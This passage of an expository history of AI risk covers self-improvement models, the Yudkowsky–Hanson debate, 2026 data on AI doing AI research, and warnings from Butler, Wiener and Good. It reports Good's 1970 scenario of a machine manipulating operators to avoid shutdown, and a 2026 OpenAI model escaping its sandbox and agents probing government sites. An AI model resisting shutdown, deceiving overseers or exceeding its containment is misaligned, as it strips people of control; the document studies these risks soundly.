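| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Solomonoff's figures are all slightly too high, but not by enough to matter. Even cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices eventually make up the difference.

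Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches 10 times its original size after 9.8 years and 100 times after 10.9, about six weeks before the infinity. If the machines did no research, computing power per dollar would keep doubling every four years, and the community would be only 4.3 times its original size after 11 years.

Solomonoff's main case was R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending a tenth of that, $10 million, each year would then start the 11-year countdown. On his assumptions, the countdown could begin in about 2025 and end at the infinity point in about 2036.

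He did not believe in the infinity, writing that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations are breaking down near that point. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those still "over the horizon" he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. Such growth supports the larger claim about society, because a research community 100 times as large might produce a century of discoveries in a year, and people would still have to absorb them. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, space travel and computers all arriving in a single year.

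Solomonoff's machines get cheaper and more numerous, but unlike in Good's argument, none of them has to be cleverer than a person. He addressed this in an afterthought, pointing out that human researchers share ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves much out, while the parts of one large machine could exchange everything. A machine with n times the capacity might therefore be much more than n times as productive. He also conceded there that his estimate of the hardware cost may have been 3 to 10 times too low.

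### What happens if each gain gets harder

In Solomonoff's second equation, the growth rate of x depends only on the number of researchers. This is a generous assumption, because it means the same amount of research always doubles computing power per dollar, whether it is the first doubling or the fiftieth. It is also premise 3 of Good's argument in mathematical form.

A small change to the equation tests how much depends on it. Suppose that further gains get harder as x rises, in proportion to x to the power b:

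d(ln x)/dt = Ac/xᵇ

If b is 0, this is Solomonoff's model. If b is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, and if b is 2, it takes four times as much. The same steps as before now give c dc = (R/A)xᵇ dx, and then:

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(xᵇ⁺¹ − 1)/(b + 1)

So once c and x are large, c grows in proportion to x to the power (b + 1)/2. Putting this back into the equation for x, its growth rate is proportional to:

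x^((b + 1)/2) / xᵇ = x^((1 − b)/2)

If b is below 1, the exponent is positive. The growth rate keeps rising as x rises, and the equation still reaches infinity at a finite date. At exactly 1 the growth rate settles at a constant, which means ordinary exponential growth. Above 1, it falls for as long as progress continues. Here is what that does to the case where R is 0.1:

| b | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Long-run growth | Years until the community is 100 times as large |
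|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Hyperbolic, infinite after 11 years | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Hyperbolic, infinite after 26 years | 20 |
| 1 | Twice as much | Exponential | 36 |
| 2 | Four times as much | Slower than exponential | 81 |

Machines improve machines in every row of the table, but in the exponential case the doubling time of x lengthens from four years and settles at about 5.3. So self-improvement alone doesn't produce an explosion. The result depends on whether research gets harder more slowly than the research workforce grows.

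The dividing line assumes a fixed yearly budget. If spending grew exponentially, progress could stay exponential even with b above 1, though part of the acceleration would then come from people spending more.

Past growth gives a rough idea of b. If x has grown at a steady rate only because the number of researchers kept rising, b is roughly the growth rate of the workforce divided by the growth rate of x. To use invented numbers, if a field must add 6% more researchers each year to keep computing power per dollar growing by 18%, b is about a third. But this only measures how hard the work was for researchers with human brains, and Yudkowsky thought that made it a poor guide.

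### Yudkowsky and Hanson on returns

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether an AI could improve itself suddenly enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made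 it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson attributed this to the fact that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better software did not improve the brains of the people writing it. In the 2013 paper he extended this point to all of human history. People have built on their gains from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could reinvest its gains in a larger or faster mind. He also argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified".

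To explain what was at stake, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from delayed decays. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

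Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- **k below 1.** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. Millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before. This is harsher than any fixed value of b in the modified model.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI contributes a growing share of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
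- **k well above 1, with immediate returns.** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and improves enormously before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Part of this dispute is about b. Yudkowsky expected an AI's returns to stay high because it could work on its own mind, while Hanson expected progress to keep requiring a great many small advances. But a low value of b would not by itself make Yudkowsky's scenario likely, because Solomonoff's c represents the whole research community, which shares what it learns. To get far ahead, a single project with a small share of c would have to make as much progress as the rest of the community combined.

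Hanson listed factors that make it less likely that one competitor will pull far ahead of the others, including information leaks between competitors and reliance on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list but gave most of his attention to a factor he added, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. The two disagreed less than the word "foom", a name for very rapid self-improvement, suggests. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected the world economy to end up doubling every one to twelve months.

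### AI doing AI research in 2026

For forty years nobody could measure any of this, because machines did almost no AI research. Now Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a measure of how much AI research AI systems do. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

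AI could lead more of the work without speeding it up. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

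Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain. The earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

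Progress can also accelerate without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April, but the cause was reasoning models, which people had developed to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress at OpenAI also sped up steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The published evidence is too thin to tell whether AI was contributing much more at Anthropic or the two estimates divide up the credit differently.

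If METR's figure is roughly right, it implies that AI makes researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

1. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grew no faster than before, the methods must have improved about 2 to 3 times as fast.
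2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour as time goes on. That brings the figure to about 10.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar number, about a 12-fold increase in their productivity from the newest internal model. METR considered those answers very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls, so the agreement shouldn't count for much.

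Cotra drew the alarming conclusion that a naive extrapolation from this leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also counts against Solomonoff's equation, in which ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, because Cotra's tenfold gain produces only a doubling. If research speed rises with the square root of c, as in step 2, the derivation above gives hyperbolic growth only when b is below 0.5. This condition is easier to meet if better methods also make experiments cheaper.

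Solomonoff's argument relied on improvements in hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture. In 2026 software looked more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came from the second stage, in which the models learned from feedback.

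This makes the fast version of Yudkowsky's loop more plausible, since a company can change its software without waiting for a new factory. But the loop still requires hardware. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

The situation in 2026 was closer to Hanson's view on whether one project could pull away, since several companies were speeding up at once and learning from one another. But Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, and by Hanson's reasoning, a company that prevents leaks is more likely to keep a lead.

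Self-improvement also still depended on people. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reported in July that no AI could yet build a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still chose which part of the code the AI should work on, and that the real gap was verification. An AI that cannot tell whether its last change was an improvement may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, put the chance of success at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

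By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought AI research was unusually easy to verify. AI had advanced fastest in the parts of mathematics where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks AI research resembles them. A company can measure whether a new training recipe produces a model that predicts text better, without understanding why it does. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In the essay with the 26% figure, he expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

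One reader objected that most of the work is choosing the right measure and finding data that teaches what one actually wants. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered partly with an experiment he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and the generation of artificial text, which AI researchers do themselves. This answers the objection well for predicting text, but less well for abilities that nobody yet knows how to score.

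Erdil, in the November podcast, was less convinced. He asked whether AIs with a fixed pool of computers and a roughly fixed supply of real data could keep finding ways to use them better, through many orders of magnitude of improvement, before the gains ran out. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

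Erdil's doubt is about b. In a fixed pool, better software immediately makes every machine researcher more productive, so c rises in step with x, and the growth rate of x is proportional to x^(1 − b). The dividing line is again at 1, or at 0.5 if labour counts only by its square root. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. One year of faster progress can't show which side of the line AI research is on, because a burst of new labour speeds up progress at first whatever b is. After that, the pace would keep rising if b were 0.25 but fall if b were 2, even though the machines would still be improving.

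## The argument that the effects could be disastrous, and what it gave people reason to do

Solomonoff's and Hanson's equations describe how fast research or output might grow. Such growth could be very good or very bad for people, as some writers saw long before AI was a field.

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that they were developing far faster than animals or plants had, and that their usefulness to people, rather than natural selection, determined which survived. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He expected people eventually to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be treated kindly because machines would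 need them for food, repairs and reproduction. But he also noted that machines were already helping to make other machines, and thought they might one day reproduce without human help.

Butler's machines could end up in charge without being hostile, because each improvement is useful to someone and people come to depend on machines a little more every day. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and wrote that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. The letter is at least half a joke, and Butler later worked the idea into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872).

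Turing told his radio audience in 1951 to expect machines to take control, and said only that it would happen in the way *Erewhon* describes. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from that year, that people would "feel greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

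### Wiener on the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a much more specific reason for concern. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from the checkers programs of the time, which could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of learning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

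1. A machine that learns can find strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. It works much faster than they do, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished.
3. They may therefore be able to stop it without knowing that they should.
4. It pursues the purpose they gave it, and people often describe their purposes incompletely.
5. So a mistake in the purpose can do its damage before anyone corrects it.

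To explain the third step, Wiener compared people to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body. For the fourth, he imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He warned that a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

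This argument applies even to machines much less intelligent than people, but the amount of harm depends on what the machine controls. The bottle factory ruins one business. A machine could cause a disaster for everyone only if people put it in charge of something as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or if it were capable enough to gain that kind of power without their help. Wiener worried about the second case too. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

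Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it doesn't address the bottle factory example, in which the machine does exactly what the programmer specified and the problem lies in the specification.

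In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. This judgment was fair for the computers of 1981, but few of them learned for themselves or acted faster than people could follow, so they were hardly a test of Wiener's argument.

### Good's proviso, and his change of mind

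Good (1959) first described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that it could lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it was therefore important to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

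His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The famous line about the last invention has a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition.

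Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but they could trust its instructions only if it was already docile. The paper's condition therefore requires the machine to be docile first, without explaining how to make it so.

By 1970, Good had a reply to people who planned to switch off the machine's power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes it. Good said the machine could recommend older men as its operators, because they would not worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. Then it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

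Later still, Good became much more pessimistic. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave him an award and asked for a biography. Writing about himself in the third person, he quoted his opening sentence from 1965 and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings. The only evidence for this is the biography, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who published the passage after Good's death. The wording is clear, but it expresses a suspicion, and Good gave little argument for it beyond competition. He had already mentioned extinction in 1959, but by 1998 he thought it more likely.

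### Four conclusions from the same premise

All these writers thought the stakes were enormous. Getting from that premise to a course of action takes further assumptions, and people have used it to argue for building AI sooner, for building it before someone less careful does, for studying how to make it safe, and for not building it.

In 1965 Good wanted to build the machine soon. This makes sense if people are in serious danger without it and will probably be able to control it. He wrote that the machines might solve the problems they created as well as those "created by microbes and men", and Barrat thinks he had the nuclear arms race in mind. How fast to go then depends on which danger is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the machine now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that ten more years of safety research would halve this, and that a controlled machine would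 end all other dangers:

- If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, waiting gives a total risk of about 6%, so it is better to wait.
- If they add up to 1% a year, waiting gives about 14%, so it is better to build now.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar case in 1988, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but thought people had very little choice but to build them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that had stopped growing. Most of these threats are very slow or very rare. They are a reason to build the machines eventually, but much less of a reason to rush than a nuclear arms race was.

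Other people have wanted to build AI first because they expected someone to build it anyway. In 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. Google had already bought DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build general AI. In 2011, while he was helping to build it, Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century. Altman's reasoning about competitors was more explicit than Legg's.

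This reasoning assumes that one's own group will be more careful than the others, that it will stay careful under pressure, and that joining the race won't speed it up. The British writer C. Maxwell Cade gave a reason to doubt the second assumption in 1966. According to a passage in Muehlhauser, he thought a government with a superhuman machine would have to choose between restricting the machine's information, which would make its advice worse, and in effect handing it control of the country. Cade expected some nation to accept the machine's guidance, because a nation that did would come to dominate the rest. The third assumption looks doubtful too. OpenAI's founders set it up partly as a counterweight to Google, and in 2021 some of its former staff, who wanted more emphasis on safety, founded Anthropic. Each group may have been more careful than those it was worried about, but each also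 added a competitor to the race.

Expecting others to go ahead doesn't by itself justify joining them. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that the people who had started the new science were in a "not very comfortable" moral position (the passage is reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). He thought that suppressing the work would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers, but he recommended that researchers inform the public and keep their own work in fields far from war and exploitation.

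The history of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how easily one of these conclusions can turn into another. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, though he remained convinced that the stakes were enormous. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

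The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this view to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom proposed heavy regulation of advanced AI as well as research, perhaps restricting development to a small set of government-approved researchers.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig wrote a textbook, first published in 1995, that became the standard introduction to AI. It included a section called "What if we do succeed?" AI researchers had spent decades trying to succeed, mostly without planning for what would happen if they did. In 2014, Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

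Anyone who chooses safety research has to believe that they can do useful work before the machine exists, and that whoever builds it will use the results. Russell later gave an example of such work. Wiener had said that people should be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Since they can't be, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person may know it is about to do harm. This may answer the problem Good raised in 1970, but only if the machine really is uncertain and treats people's choices as evidence.

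People have argued against building AI at all on both moral and practical grounds. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as those that call for compassion, even if computers could do them. This moral argument gives researchers a reason to refuse such work regardless of what others do, and it applies even if AI isn't powerful.

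In a 2000 article in the magazine Wired, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because their products might copy themselves out of control. He pointed to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons as precedents. His proposal requires an agreement that nearly everyone keeps and that inspectors can verify, because if only some countries stop, the rest can carry on, and one researcher who stays out of AI hardly changes whether others build it.

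### The reply that it was too early to worry

For most of this period, the usual objection was that nobody knew how to build a thinking machine. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading neural network researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The serious argument behind the joke is that safety work might be wasted if the machine never arrives, that it might address the wrong kind of machine, and that people closer to the machine's arrival will know more and have more resources.

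In 1970 Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the effects would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for that purpose. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Kingdom of Machines* (2014) quotes an interview from the same year in which Wilczek made the same point about timing. He said a real problem might be 5, 10, 20 or 30 years away, but it was certainly not too early to think about it.

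When to start work on safeguards depends more on how much warning people will get than on when advanced AI will arrive. If safeguards take 20 years to develop and clear signs of advanced AI appear only five years before it does, anyone who waits for the signs will finish 15 years late, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. *Superintelligence FAQ*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a case in which waiting would be fine. If AI took 50 years to get from average human ability to far beyond it, people could test and correct the machines along the way, and there would be little point in planning now for the AIs of 2190. People who expected an intelligence explosion thought there would be much less time between those stages, which gave them a reason to start early.

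The objection is stronger when applied to what work was possible at the time. Good could make his point about the power switch in 1970 without knowing how anyone would build an intelligent machine, because it applies to almost any such machine. But nobody could yet have designed a monitor to read a language model's written reasoning. A few people could have done useful work defining the problem, but a large research programme would probably have spent most of its money studying the wrong kinds of machine.

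It was also hard for researchers working towards general AI to argue that the chance of success was too low for anyone to study the consequences, if they thought it was high enough to justify spending their careers on it. A researcher who only wanted a better program for recognising speech could make this objection more consistently.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for concern, the incident and early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which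 a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after those two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI began a second pause after a research model gained limited internet access. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to AI agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

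In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented the pauses as part of a policy of slowing down whenever the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as people intend), so it also had to contain its models during research. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

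These measures address the problem of speed that Wiener described in 1960. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone must first recognize that the order is needed. Help Net Security reported that the company's target in August was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and a fast model can do a great deal in that time.

The incidents were the immediate cause of the pauses, so the pauses are not evidence that OpenAI acted on Wiener's or Good's arguments alone. Still, the company had decided in advance that a certain level of hacking ability would call for stricter safeguards, and it began to respond before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would press for a common international approach to deciding when to slow or stop AI development. In 1998, Good had expected competition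 between countries to make such an agreement impossible.

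## Why progress seemed doubtful

Wiener, Good and Moravec could describe what thinking machines would do to society without showing that anyone could build one. For most of the twentieth century, many scientists were skeptical. Some thought a thinking machine was impossible. Others thought it was possible, but too far off for anyone then working to live to see. Others doubted only that the methods of the day would ever produce one.

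These doubts give a young researcher different reasons to stay away. If machine intelligence is impossible, working on it is pointless, except for what the attempt might teach. If it is two centuries away, a researcher could still help lay the foundations, but should not expect to change society. If only the method is wrong, it makes sense to look for another one.

### Could a machine think at all?

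Good recalled in 1962 that when Turing first wrote about thinking computers, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Good blamed "primitive scientific induction": scientists had seen many machines, none of them intelligent, and concluded that none ever would be. At conferences people liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong.

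In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) attributed doubts about what machines could do to people's experience of existing ones. People see thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and they naturally conclude that machines in general are like this. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English, and that it is therefore silly to learn French.

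He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing then answered nine objections. He had little patience with the claim that thinking requires an immortal soul, or with the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful. He took telepathy seriously, since he believed the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room. The other six objections were more substantial:

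| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are some that it must get wrong or never answer | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits, and catching out one machine is not a victory over all of them |
| A machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is not thinking | Nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, but people politely assume that others have them |
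| A machine will never be kind, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and so on | People rarely support such claims, and mostly generalise from machines with tiny memories |
| A machine cannot originate anything (from Ada Lovelace, writing in 1842 about a planned mechanical computer) | Machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a fact at once |
| Nerves vary smoothly, while computers move in steps | The interrogator could not tell, because a computer can imitate the imprecise answers of a smoothly varying machine |
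| No set of rules covers everything a person might have to do | People may still follow laws of nature, even if they have no rule book |

Turing took the sonnet objection from a 1949 lecture by a Professor Jefferson. Unlike the other objections, it doesn't imply that the machine will fail at anything, so someone could accept it completely and still expect machines to transform the economy.

The objection about rules caused the most trouble later. Turing accepted its premise that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. His reply shows that people might still be machines, but it doesn't help an engineer write rules for a machine, which most AI researchers spent the next few decades trying to do. Turing himself proposed teaching the machine instead.

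Turing's positive case rested on his 1936 result that one computer, suitably programmed, can do the work of any other. If the brain works enough like a computer, some program would do what it does. But knowing that a program exists does not help anyone find it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, made this point in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length. A computer can copy another machine only if someone can describe that machine in full detail, and nobody could describe the brain that way. Turing admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

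By 1962 Good thought the cliché about computers was becoming less convincing, since they could now play draughts and prove simple theorems. His best example was an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) traced this proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program had still found it without being told, but rediscovering a known proof was weak evidence that machines could contribute anything new to mathematics.

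Turing offered a test of his view by predicting that in about fifty years, a computer would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes. No computer could do this in 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version with five-minute conversations, and interrogators took the best language model for the human 73% of the time. This happened about 25 years later than Turing expected, but it showed that the people who had called it impossible were wrong.

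### The dates that passed

Many of the field's founders believed not only that machine intelligence was possible, but that they would see it soon.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
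| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Still untrue of much physical work in 2026 |
| Good, 1962: machines will set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | Missed by decades |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed by decades |

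By 1970, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was sixteen years later than the date he had predicted eight years earlier.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate some of this early hype. He notes that in the same passage as the twenty-year forecast, Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This is a weak defence, because people can have a comparative advantage even when machines can do everything, and Simon's claim about what machines could do was clear. Muehlhauser's other example is much stronger. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was carelessly written, even getting Turing's first name wrong by calling him "Ronald".

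Many optimists thought that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and that mastering it would reveal principles that worked everywhere. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so reading a sentence, which any child can learn, looked easier by comparison. It turned out to be far harder. People had misjudged it because they are poor at telling how much work their brains do when a task feels effortless.

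*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tries to judge the 1955 Dartmouth proposal by what people knew at the time. The researchers who wrote the proposal had designed working computers and had a long record of breaking hard problems into simple models, and their plan showed that they understood many of the difficulties. The paper concludes that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. It identifies one warning sign, which was how little memory computers had. An advanced IBM computer of the period had 73,728 bits, so anyone who hoped to get intelligence out of it was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary.

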